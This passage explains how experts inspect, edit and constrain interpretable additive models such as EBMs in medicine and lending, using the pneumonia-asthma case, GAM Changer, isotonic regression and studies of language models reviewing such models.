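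### Falling risk where data are thin

Caruana and colleagues suspected that the dip in the age curve above 100 came from mild overfitting, meaning the model had learned accidents of its training data. The error bars there were wide enough to be consistent with constant risk. But they also mentioned that people who live this long may have inherited traits that help them survive. The data include too few patients of that age to show which explanation is right.

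### When different curves make the same predictions

So far the expert has assumed that a bad pattern will appear on the graph of the feature it concerns. Concurvity can make that assumption false. It exists for feature *i* when some curve of that feature is close to a sum of curves of the other features:

*h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) ≈ Σ *h*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ), summed over all *j* ≠ *i*

One can then pick any number Δ, add Δ*h*ᵢ to the feature's own curve, and subtract Δ*h*ⱼ from each of the others:

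Σ *f*(*x*) ≈ [*f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Δ*h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)] + Σ [*f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − Δ*h*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)]

The graphs change, but the predictions stay almost the same. Take asthma and inhaler use again, and suppose that the two nearly always occur together. These two models, with invented scores, treat a patient who has asthma and an inhaler identically:

| | Asthma | Inhaler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
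| Model B | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Model B is Model A with Δ = 0.5. A doctor who reads Model A will notice the bad rule, but in Model B asthma seems to raise the risk, as it should, so the doctor may well look no further.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data with seven features, using GAMs whose curves are small neural networks. By design, only features 1, 5 and 6 directly affected the outcome. But feature 5 was roughly the square of feature 3, so a curve of feature 3 could take its place:

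| Features in the model | Typical error on test data |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.521 |
| 1, 5 and 6 | 0.528 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.539 |

The outcome included random noise of about 0.5, so no model could have an error much below that. The errors of the two smaller models differed by 0.011, about as much as the error varied when the researchers repeated the training. Yet someone who read one model would conclude that feature 5 mattered and feature 3 did not, and someone who read the other would conclude the opposite. The researchers knew the right answer because the data were artificial, but nobody could look it up for hospital records.

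The same effect can also appear in either a curve or a pair term. Adding any pattern to the age curve and subtracting it from the heat map for age and cancer does not change any prediction. If the heat map holds the pattern, a doctor might see a flat age curve and think that the model ignores age.

The direction of an effect can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues give the formula

min(*x*₁, *x*₂) − 0.1*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂

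where min means the smaller of the two values. Written this way, each feature's own curve slopes downward. But if both features are equal and rise by 1, the pair term adds 1 and the curves subtract only 0.2, so the result rises by 0.8. The two features in the example are strongly correlated and usually do rise together. Anyone who read only the single-feature curves would get the direction wrong for most cases.

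### How the fitting method changes the graphs

Chang and colleagues fitted GAMs to ten datasets with nine different methods. Four of the best had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, so accuracy gave little reason to choose between them. Their graphs could still differ greatly. In one dataset, the task was to predict which of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. A GAM made of smooth splines showed a strong effect of race, while a greedy version of the EBM, with slightly higher accuracy, showed almost none.

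The greedy version may never update a weaker feature if stronger features correlated with it can replace it. The model can then attribute the effect of race to other features, where a reader may not recognise it. The ordinary EBM of the time, which updated every feature in turn, showed a larger effect of race. Chang and colleagues tested a fully greedy version, so it's unclear how much the newer mixture of greedy and regular steps in InterpretML hides such effects.

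The method also affects which faults an expert can see. The spline model couldn't fit the sharp drop at 332 in the oxygen measure, so its curve bent between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. A doctor who inspected it would have seen no sign that someone had filled in missing values.

Chang and colleagues recommend GAMs built from trees, partly because these can show such anomalies. Their own tests give the EBM only moderate support. They generated outcomes from known curves and scored each method on how well it recovered them, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. In the least favourable conditions, a method that favours flat stretches averaged 54, a GAM built with the tree program XGBoost 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35. (Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, was one of the researchers.)

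### Why a curve is not a causal effect

The curves wouldn't show what would happen if someone changed a feature, even if only one set fitted the data. In the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, the six terms that most raised one patient's risk were all drugs, including chemotherapy, steroids and a medicine for nausea, and together they added more than 1.5 points. Caruana and colleagues read the drugs as signs of a cancer that might not be responding to treatment, so withholding them would not have made the patient safer.

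An expert who reads the model's rules as causal can therefore remove a useful one. The curve for a nausea medicine helps predict who will return to hospital, which is what the hospital wanted from this model, but it looks absurd as a statement about causes because the medicine doesn't send people back.

Caruana and colleagues list five possible causes of an odd detail in a curve: overfitting, correlation with another feature, interaction with another feature, something nobody recorded, or a real phenomenon. They add that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model can change the other features' curves. Zhao and Welsch warn against using their program's learned cut-offs as diagnostic thresholds unless domain experts have validated them.

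### Penalties, extra models and other remedies

Centring sets only the height of each curve. A stricter version requires every row and every column of a heat map to average zero, so the map for age and cancer can't contain a pattern that depends on age alone. Concurvity can still occur under either rule.

Siems and colleagues proposed a penalty for it in 2023. Their program minimises

prediction error + *λ* × average correlation between the curves' contributions

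A larger *λ* pushes the program harder towards curves that don't overlap. This reportedly makes the curves more stable without much loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found two weaknesses. If two features are identical, the program chooses arbitrarily which one to keep. Correlation also measures only straight-line relationships, so two curves can have a low correlation and still depend on each other.

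The penalty could make a bad rule easier to delete, because the rule is more likely to be in one place. It could also make the rule harder to find, if the program happens to keep inhaler use and drop asthma. Caruana advises experts to leave suspect features in during training so that the model learns the bad pattern as fully as it can, and to edit the model afterwards. If the Pittsburgh team had removed asthma before training, a related feature could have picked up part of the same pattern.

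Zhang and colleagues conclude that experts should see several good models instead of one. A doctor who finds a score of −0.3 for asthma in one model and +0.2 in another learns that the data can't separate asthma from something else. But experts would have more to read, since ten versions of the pneumonia model would have 560 graphs. Caruana also suggests comparing graphs from different years or data sources, which could reveal a recording habit found at only one hospital.

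### Language models as first readers

Since reading so many graphs is tedious, researchers have asked language models to review them first. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the graphs of an EBM trained on the pneumonia data. They supplied each graph as a list of ranges and scores, one graph at a time, because the whole model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once. They then asked it for a ranked list of surprises.

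GPT-4 reported, for example, that risk fell at very high levels of creatinine, a substance that builds up when the kidneys fail. Its possible explanations, that such patients were rare or had received more aggressive care, are sensible things to check. But its list of the six most surprising features omitted asthma and included blood pressure. Its stated reason for including blood pressure was that risk fell as systolic pressure rose, even though high blood pressure is dangerous. This looks like a false alarm, because very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in acutely ill patients.

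Lengerich and colleagues also accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4. When they asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 converted the age score of 0.29 directly into a 57% chance of death, leaving out the baseline. Adding the baseline of −2.197 that Caruana and colleagues give for a 10% death rate brings the total to −1.907, which is a risk of about 13%.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, measured basic graph reading on 31 graphs from several datasets:

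| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value from a graph | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a graph that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

Lengerich and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was using the graphs or repeating what it had learned in training. In a model of who survived the Titanic, they swapped the scores for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the chance of survival, and noted that this was counterintuitive. GPT-3.5 was much less reliable. When they asked it for surprises in a pneumonia model without giving it the model, it invented five, including effects of smoking and the season, neither of which is in the pneumonia data.

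*MoRE-LLM* (Koebler, Thon and Buettner, 2025) combines a black-box model with if-then rules that imitate it for particular kinds of case. GPT-4 reads the rules and can rewrite or delete them, and a gate then learns when to use the rules instead of the black box. In one diabetes rule, GPT-4 raised an age threshold from 41 to 45 and lowered a body mass index threshold from 35.3 to 30, the usual cut-off for obesity.

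With a neural network as the black box, GPT-4's changes had these effects:

| Data | Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 21 → 10 | 76% → 76% |
| Income | 21 → 15 | 85% → 84% |
| Credit | 21 → 13 | 74% → 69% |

The rules decided only 12% to 14% of the test cases, so these accuracies mostly reflect the network. The gate avoids rules that fit the training data badly, which protects against a rule that GPT-4 has made up. But if GPT-4 corrected the asthma rule so that asthma raised the risk, the gate would tend to avoid the corrected rule too, because it would fit the hospital records worse.

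*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) gives the language model a narrower job. A program first screens candidate rules statistically. The language model then accepts or rejects each one based on clinical plausibility. It receives only the rule and summary figures, never data on individual patients.

Liu and Yang (2026) gave a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, a harder test in November 2026, described in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models, including EBMs and neural networks, on data from a large stroke trial. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. A copy might underestimate the risk of one group of patients, reverse a known risk factor or contain an arbitrary jump. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It couldn't see inside the models and could only submit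 invented patients and receive predictions.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and nearly always listed it first. All three misses involved the smallest reversed risk factor. But an expert would still have a lot to sort through, because it also reported many other problems, mostly small steps in the predictions. There were about 22 of these problems per audit for the EBMs, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failures described something real but too small to pass the check, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model.

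GPT-6 Astra also listed relationships that it found medically unexpected in the eight unaltered models. Liu and Yang tested whether these held in patients who joined the trial later, and compared them with candidates from a simple statistical scan:

| Source | Held in later patients | Held, of those that first passed a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% of 601 | 33% of 103 |
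| Statistical scan | 28% of 101 | 30% of 82 |
| Random pairs of features | 6% of 348 | 12% of 17 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the scan's list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. In that column, the two did about equally well. Even after the check, two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's surprises did not hold up. An expert who finds an unexpected pattern in a model should probably suspect noise before suspecting a medical discovery.

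The results also bear on the Pittsburgh team's decision to reject its neural network because nobody could tell what else was wrong with it. GPT-6 Astra found every flaw planted in the neural networks without seeing their weights. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study of simulated networks by the same two researchers, found that language models with a calculation tool audited networks of up to 38,401 weights equally well with and without access to the weights. So people can now search a black box for faults far more thoroughly than they could in the 1990s.

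A purpose-written script did even better in the stroke study, finding all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for. Their prompt to GPT-6 Astra named the same three. The Pittsburgh team was worried about flaws that nobody had thought to look for, and the stroke study didn't test whether a language model can find those.

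## How experts change a learned rule

An expert changes a rule in an explainable boosting machine (EBM) by overwriting some of the scores in one curve's table and leaving the other curves alone. This rule edit affects every later patient the rule covers. In a case override, by contrast, a doctor sets aside the model's prediction for one patient without changing the model.

### Five ways to redraw a curve

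Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe GAM Changer, a free program for editing curves in a web browser. (The team included Caruana and two doctors.) The user selects part of a curve and chooses an edit:

| Edit | Effect on the selected scores | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Sets them to zero | Remove the asthma rule |
| Align | Gives them all the score at the left or right end, or their average | Flatten a drop in risk among the very old |
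| Interpolate | Replaces them with a straight line between the two ends | Smooth out a sudden jump |
| Drag | Moves them up or down by any amount | Make asthma raise the risk |
| Force monotone | Changes them as little as possible so that they only rise, or only fall | Remove small dips |

Programmers can also make some of these edits in code. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification* page has a one-line command that forces the age curve to rise. Another command multiplies a term by any factor, so an expert who thinks an effect is real but exaggerated can halve it.

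Deleting is the simplest edit. For the 86-year-old with asthma in the earlier example, deleting the asthma term raised the predicted risk from 14.8% to 17.6%. It also affects patients without asthma, because the centred term had added 0.05 to their scores. Here are the predictions for that patient and for someone identical who doesn't have asthma:

| Asthma term | Score with asthma | Score without | Risk with asthma | Risk without |
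|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | −0.20 | +0.05 | 14.8% | 18.3% |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Redrawn | +0.20 | −0.05 | 20.6% | 16.8% |

After the deletion, asthma makes no difference to the predicted risk, which the Pittsburgh doctors would still have thought wrong. Caruana and colleagues also suggest redrawing the term so that asthma raises the risk. But the +0.20 in the table is invented, and the hospital records can't supply the real figure because they cover only admitted patients. Redrawing a rule takes more knowledge than deleting it, because the expert has to know roughly what is right, not only that the rule is wrong.

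### Forcing a curve to rise

To make a curve monotone, the program uses a method called isotonic regression. Suppose the selected part of the curve has *K* ranges, with a learned score *s*ₖ and *w*ₖ patients in range *k*. The program finds the new scores *g*ₖ that minimise

Σ *w*ₖ(*g*ₖ − *s*ₖ)², subject to *g*₁ ≤ *g*₂ ≤ … ≤ *g*ₖ ≤ … ≤ *g*_K

This is ordinary weighted least squares with the added condition that the scores never fall. Moving a score a long way costs more than moving it a little, and moving the score of a range with many patients costs more than moving one with few. In this invented example, risk dips in the third range:

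| Range | Patients | Learned score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The program goes through the scores from left to right until it reaches one that is lower than the score before it. Here 0.20 follows 0.30, so it merges the two ranges and gives both their weighted average:

(50 × 0.30 + 150 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.225

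The program then compares the merged score with the one before it. If the merged score had been below 0.10, the program would have merged the first range too. The scores are now 0.10, 0.225, 0.225 and 0.40, which never fall, so the program stops.

For this change, the weighted sum of squared differences is 50 × 0.075² + 150 × 0.025², or 0.375. Lowering the second range to 0.20 would have given 0.5, and raising the third to 0.30 would have given 1.5. Merging also leaves the average score across all 380 patients unchanged, so a centred curve stays centred.

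Isotonic regression works well when the dips are noise. Caruana gives the example of a model trained with differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect the people in the data. In that model, people aged 80 seemed to be at lower risk than people aged 77 or 82, and isotonic regression removed the dip.

The compromise may be less welcome if the dip endangers patients. The method doesn't identify whether the dip or the peak before it is the mistake, so it lowers the scores of the 50 patients in the second range and raises those of the 150 in the third. A doctor who worries mainly about missing sick patients might prefer to raise the third range to the level of the second, which adds 0.10 to 150 scores and lowers none.

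By default, InterpretML's command for making a curve monotone decides from the data whether the curve should rise or fall. If the data have the direction wrong, as they did for asthma, the default keeps the error. The command also changes only the feature's own curve. The 2015 pneumonia model had pair terms, shown as heat maps, for age with cancer and for age with breathing rate. Either could make the total risk fall with age even after an expert had forced the age curve to rise. The InterpretML documentation recommends leaving out a feature's pair terms if the feature must be monotone everywhere.

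### Editing a sepsis model for children

Wang and colleagues used GAM Changer to edit a model that predicted whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor on the team had trained the model on records of 26,564 children from a large hospital. Its inputs were seven measurements, such as temperature and heart rate, and 83 yes-or-no features that recorded whether words like "fever" or "fall" appeared in the child's main complaint. Its AUC on test data was 0.865. The doctor edited the model while sharing a screen with three other researchers, who discussed each change.

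The temperature curve was roughly U-shaped, which made sense because both high fever and abnormally low temperature are signs of severe sepsis. But risk peaked at about 96°F (35.6°C) and was lower at 95°F, although a colder child should be in at least as much danger. The doctor drew a straight line from 95°F to 96.5°F to remove the peak.

Risk was level from 100°F to 104°F (37.8°C to 40°C), except for a small dip in the last degree. The team thought fever-lowering drugs might explain the level stretch. They suspected the dip appeared because doctors wait to see how a feverish child responds to these drugs, so sepsis treatment starts too late for the model to count it. The dip could make sick children look healthier than they are, so the doctor flattened it.

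The curve dipped several more times between 104°F and 105.5°F, and the doctor used isotonic regression to force it to rise. The doctor considered this edit conservative and said that removing a model's unpredictable behaviour was "deeply safer", because a child whose temperature fell in one of the dips might fail to trigger the model and die. That is a good reason to fill in the dips, but isotonic regression also lowers the peaks between them, so some children's scores must have gone down.

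The curve for breathing rate shows why the choice of edit matters. The feature was the difference between the child's rate and the normal rate for that age. Risk fluctuated between 7 and 40 breaths a minute above normal, and the team considered replacing this stretch with a straight line. They decided against it because the line would have erased a fairly level section between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. Rates in this range are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a lung infection, and few of these children need treatment for sepsis. The team instead used isotonic regression, which removed the falls in risk but kept the level section. Risk also dropped for children who breathed at least 21 times a minute less than normal. The doctor knew of no physiological reason for this drop and flattened it.

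Systolic blood pressure was also measured against the normal value for the child's age. Risk peaked at 15 points below normal and fell at lower pressures. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the program had readings more than 20 points below normal, and most of those readings were probably errors. The doctor nevertheless gave every reading more than 15 points below normal the peak score of 0.38. Risk also rose suddenly when pressure was more than 95 points above normal. Those readings were probably errors too, but the doctor left the rise unchanged.

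The doctor kept the scores high for implausible readings at both ends of the curve because missing a child with sepsis is worse than raising a false alarm. An expert who only wanted the curve to match reality might have lowered them. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, since false alarms do much more harm there. So the edits reflect the doctor's values as well as medical knowledge, and another hospital could reasonably make different ones. But if an expert resolves every doubt by raising a score, the model will flag more healthy children, and staff may start to ignore it.

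### Editing the pneumonia model

Wang and colleagues also edited an additive model of the 14,199 pneumonia inpatients. Its AUC was 0.853. This time a machine-learning researcher made the changes while discussing them with a doctor and two colleagues.

The risk score fell so sharply after age 100 that these patients scored about the same as people 30 years younger. The team decided it would be wrong to deprive very old patients of care without strong evidence that their risk was lower, so they raised the scores to match those of slightly younger patients.

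The team also smoothed the jump between ages 86 and 87, where the predicted chance of death rose by 4.89%. They drew a straight line from 81 to 87, so the rise starts earlier and patients just below the jump are less likely to miss care. Finally, they deleted the effect of asthma. They called this conservative, because asthma arguably should raise the risk, and wanted more experiments before going further.

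*GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the tool, reports that two black-box models trained on these patients, an XGBoost model and a random forest, also learned the odd age pattern, but that it was harder to detect in them.

### What the program shows before an edit is saved

Raising the scores of patients over 100 reduced the model's accuracy by 0.0004, which is two more wrong predictions among the 5,000 training patients the program was checking. Both patients had survived, but the edited model classified them as likely to die.

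GAM Changer can also calculate accuracy for only the patients whose scores an edit changes. There were 28 of them, so two new mistakes amount to 7% of the group. This is much more informative than the 0.0004 change in overall accuracy, because most edits affect few patients and even a disastrous edit to the rule for a rare condition would barely change that figure. Users can also check accuracy for a subgroup, such as women.

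Another panel shows how the affected patients differ from all patients. For each feature, it compares the distribution of values in the two groups, and it lists the features with the largest differences first. The patients over 100 were disproportionately women, since women tend to live longer. Someone who edited only the age curve might not have realised that the edit would mostly affect women.

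The program records each edit and its time, along with a note where the user can give a reason. Users can undo an edit or return to any earlier version, and must review and confirm every edit before saving the model.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues wrote that a large hospital would use an adapted version of the edited sepsis model, and that they planned to study its performance over time. No report of its use or of that study seems to have appeared since. Wang and colleagues also didn't report how the edits changed the model's AUC. The case studies show that doctors can make edits they find sensible, but not that the edits helped patients.

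Hospitals now have newer models to consider. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* tested models on 719,298 emergency visits by children and reported AUCs of 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.94 for boosted trees. These aren't directly comparable with 0.865, because the patients and the definition of sepsis were different.

### Why removing the feature can leave the rule in place

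It might seem safer to remove a suspect feature from the data and train the model again, so that nobody has to redraw anything by hand. The trouble is that other features can take over its effect. For a linear model fitted by least squares, a standard formula gives the size of this takeover. Suppose the full model is

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + error

If one drops *x*₁ and fits the model again, the weight of *x*₂ changes from *b*₂ to

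*b*₂ + *b*₁*d*

where *d* is the amount by which *x*₁ tends to rise when *x*₂ rises by one.

Let *x*₁ be asthma and *x*₂ be inhaler use, and suppose the model predicts the risk of death directly, in percentage points. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The baseline risk is 11%. Asthma lowers it by 3 points because of the extra care, and using an inhaler raises it by 0.5. Of the patients who use an inhaler, 80% have asthma, compared with 5% of the others, so *d* is 0.80 − 0.05, or 0.75. After someone drops asthma and retrains the model, the weight of inhaler use becomes

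0.5 + (−3 × 0.75) = −1.75

Inhaler use now appears to protect patients. The baseline also falls slightly, to 10.85%, because a few patients without inhalers have asthma. A patient with both asthma and an inhaler gets these predictions:

| Model | Asthma weight | Inhaler weight | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3 | +0.5 | 8.5% |
| Asthma weight set to zero after training | 0 | +0.5 | 11.5% |
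| Asthma dropped, model retrained | none | −1.75 | 9.1% |

Setting the asthma weight to zero removes the whole 3-point reduction, while retraining without asthma leaves 2.4 points of it in place. Retraining also extends the reduction to people who use an inhaler for other reasons, and an expert who looks for a bad asthma rule in the new model will find no asthma term. The formula isn't exact for models that work in log odds or use curves, but the same thing happens in them.

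This is why Caruana advises experts to keep a suspect feature during training and edit its effect afterwards. He likewise suggests training an additive model with race and gender included, looking at what it has learned from them, and removing that effect before anyone uses the model.

A related method works for other kinds of model. UMass Amherst's *How to train models that do not propagate discrimination?* describes training a model with the protected feature and then averaging its predictions over the values of that feature. In its example, a model assesses applicants using their race, their type of degree and whether they attended a public or private institution. If race were left out of training, the model could use the type of institution as a proxy for it. Averaging removes the effect of race without giving the type of institution a new effect. Deleting a centred term from an additive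 model does the same thing on the scale of the scores, because the term's average is already zero.

Concurvity can still spoil an edit made after training, because the inhaler term may already hold part of the asthma effect. The expert should check both terms.

### Monotone constraints during training

An expert who knows in advance whether a curve should rise or fall can require that direction during training. Lenders often do this because they expect the risk of default to rise with missed payments and fall with income. American lenders must also tell applicants why they were refused, and it would be hard to defend refusing someone for having missed too few payments.

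Lenders commonly use boosted trees, which add up hundreds of decision trees, each one correcting the errors of those before. XGBoost, a popular program for building them, enforces a monotone constraint in two steps. Suppose that risk must rise with the share of income that goes on debt, and that the program is considering a split at 40%. (The scores here are invented.)

1. It calculates a score for each side of the split. If the borrowers with less debt would get the higher score, it rejects the split. Suppose instead that they get 0.10 and the others get 0.30, so it accepts.
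2. It sets a limit halfway between the two scores, at 0.20. However it later divides the borrowers with less debt, none of them can score above 0.20 in this tree, and none of the borrowers with more debt can score below it.

Without the limit, the program might next divide both groups by length of employment, and give new employees a score of 0.35 if they had little debt and 0.25 if they had a lot. A new employee could then seem safer by borrowing more. Every tree obeys the constraint, so their sum does too. Nobody can read hundreds of trees together, so the model is still a black box, but the lender can be certain that more debt will never make an applicant seem safer if nothing else about the applicant changes.

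Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much accuracy models lose under such constraints. He used three programs to train boosted trees on five public datasets, with and without constraints based on economic reasoning. The table shows averages over the three programs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise), so an increase means worse predictions.

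| Dataset | Cases | Features constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish companies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 2.4% would take an AUC of 0.900 to 0.878. On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely lowered AUC. The German results are too uncertain to show whether the constraints raised or lowered it, because the test set had only 300 cases.

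AUC understates how much performance the constrained models lost on the Polish data. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, and the constrained models did 14% to 16% worse on a measure that focuses on finding those companies. Koklev suspects that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of this size. Some of the financial ratios may also lack a steady relationship with bankruptcy, and one dataset isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. He advises constraining only features whose effect has a clear direction, and usually leaving age unconstrained because its effect is often U-shaped.

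He also trained XGBoost with every constraint reversed, so that higher income, for example, had to mean higher risk. AUC fell by an average of 8.6%, compared with 0.9% with the correct constraints. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it fell by 21.2%, compared with 0.2%.

Constraining a feature during training can fail to remove a bad rule for the same reason as dropping the feature, because the model can learn the rule from correlated features instead. InterpretML's developers reported in GitHub's *Monotone models* discussion that constrained models tended to do this. If a constraint stops the asthma term from lowering the risk, the inhaler term can lower it instead. This may partly explain why constraints reduced the accuracy of Koklev's models so little, since most datasets had many unconstrained features.

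EBMs have supported monotonicity constraints during training since March 2024, but the release notes, *Version 0.6.0* (paulbkoch, 2024), still recommend applying isotonic regression after training. The other curves are fixed by then, so they can't adapt in ways that hide the problem, but they also can't adapt to make up for lost accuracy.

### Why test accuracy can't judge the edit

Koklev's results with reversed constraints suggest that if a constraint greatly reduces accuracy, it is probably in the wrong direction. He recommends reconsidering any constraint that reduces accuracy as much as a reversed one does. This is sensible if the data are sound, but it could have led the Pittsburgh team to reject the right edit, because the asthma rule fitted their records.

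An invented example shows how the score can reward the wrong model. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when hospitals treat them aggressively, but 20% would die at home. The original model predicts 5% for all of them, and an expert edits it to predict 15%. If the true death rate is *q* and the model predicts *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². This gives:

| Model | Brier score on hospital records | Brier score if the patients stayed at home |
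|---|---|---|
| Original, predicts 5% | 0.0475 | 0.1825 |
| Edited, predicts 15% | 0.0575 | 0.1625 |

The edit makes the model less accurate on every set of records from hospitals that treat asthma this way, but better for deciding who can safely stay at home. The team sees only the loss of accuracy. A small loss doesn't prove that an edit is right, because the edit may just affect few patients.

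The children's sepsis model has a related problem because it predicts whether a child was treated for sepsis. If doctors missed a case, the records count that child as not having needed treatment, so an edit that made the model flag such children would lower its measured accuracy. Yet the edits were partly meant to catch children whom doctors might overlook.

A widely used sepsis model for adults, sold by the medical records company Epic, shows how misleading such agreement can be. Researchers tested it on 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, it correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. When they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62%. In University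 of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the researchers say they suspect that some of the model's data reflect what doctors already believed about the patient, in which case its predictions were partly based on the doctors' own suspicions.

Choosing test data from before doctors act can therefore expose some faults. It wouldn't have exposed the Pittsburgh team's asthma rule, because asthma was already on the patients' records and the later treatment changed the outcome.

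Data from another hospital would help if that hospital worked differently. Records from a hospital that writes down every heart rate would reveal the problem with the zeros in the pneumonia data. But if every hospital gives asthma patients priority, asthma will look protective in all their records, and adding more records will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Randomly sending some asthma patients home would settle the question, but Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care is usually unethical. Researchers could instead randomise whether doctors see the edited model's advice, and leave every doctor free to admit anyone. That would be more acceptable, but it would test the whole model rather than a single edit. If an edit changes the advice for only a small share of patients, detecting its effect could take a very large trial.

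The remaining option is to estimate the effect of treatment from existing records. Suppose that 70% of asthma patients have mild pneumonia and 30% have severe pneumonia, and that 2% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe cases would die at home (invented figures again). If all of them stayed at home, the death rate would be

0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 40% = 13.4%

But doctors mostly send home the mild cases. If 95% of the asthma patients at home have mild pneumonia, only 3.9% of them will die. A researcher who knows how severe each case was can correct for this by calculating the death rate at home separately for mild and severe cases, then weighting each rate by the share of all asthma patients whose pneumonia is that severe.

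This correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' survival, and if some severely ill patients stayed at home. The project's main dataset contained only inpatients, so it could not be used to estimate the risk at home. The smaller dataset of 2,287 patients included some whom doctors had sent home, but probably few with both asthma and severe pneumonia.

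Retraining can undo even a correct edit. Suppose a hospital uses the edited model, admits its asthma patients and saves most of them. Its new records will again show that asthma patients rarely die. Anyone who retrains the model on those records will get the old rule back, so the hospital has to repeat the edit, or at least the inspection, after each retraining.

### Can an expert insert any rule at all?

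A data scientist in finance who tried GAM Changer in a small user study objected that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", and the drag tool does allow this. A lender could lower the risk scores of applicants from a favoured group and describe the edit as smoothing. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards can't guarantee that users won't add a harmful bias or deliberately manipulate predictions, and they call for guidelines and for research on how to audit edits.

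Another participant thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learns the expected pattern. But someone still has to decide what to expect and when to stop, and usually no one records the discarded versions. People who build black-box models can influence what the model learns just as freely, because they choose the features and can change the outcomes in the training data. The Pittsburgh team, for example, could have relabelled its asthma patients as dead. Hand editing mainly makes such changes quicker and lets people make them without knowing how to program.

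Additive models have an advantage here, because an auditor can measure exactly what an edit did. If *f*_old and *f*_new are the curve before and after the edit, then every patient's score changes by

*f*_new(*x*) − *f*_old(*x*)

An auditor can compare the original and edited versions to see what changed, without relying on the editor's notes. If a lender lowered some applicants' scores and called the edit smoothing, an auditor with both curves would see the drop. With a retrained black box, the auditor can compare the old and new predictions case by case, but no single curve accounts for the difference.

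An organisation can also restrict which editing tools people can use. With isotonic regression, a user chooses only a stretch of the curve and whether it should rise or fall, while dragging allows any shape. A hospital could let a doctor remove small dips without approval, but require a second doctor and outside evidence before anyone reverses the direction of a rule. The second doctor would have to judge the evidence, because comparing the curves before and after an edit shows which patients the edit affects and by how much, but not whether asthma is dangerous.

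## How well people inspect and overrule models

Even after experts have edited a model's rules, the doctors who use it can still override its prediction for a particular patient. This takes different skills from editing a rule. Doctors editing a rule can take as long as they need to study the curve, discuss it with colleagues and ask whether it makes sense for everyone it covers. When overriding a prediction, they may have only a few minutes, but they may know things about the patient that aren't in the model's inputs.

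Editing a model's rule can also affect many cases, while overriding a prediction affects only one. Suppose a model wrongly recommends home treatment for all 80 pneumonia patients with asthma whom a hospital sees in a year, and doctors notice the error 70% of the time (invented figures). If doctors can only override, they would send home 24 patients who should have stayed. One correct edit to the asthma rule would protect all 80, but a bad edit would also affect all 80. An experiment on how well people override predictions therefore doesn't show how well experts edit rules, or vice versa.

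### Reading the graphs

Experts need to read a model's curves correctly before they can judge them. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether twelve doctors from the anaesthesiology and intensive care department of University Hospital Münster could do this. They had trained a GA2M to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, and they picked eight of its 68 graphs, four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. The doctors watched a ten-minute video about such models and then answered questions about each graph.

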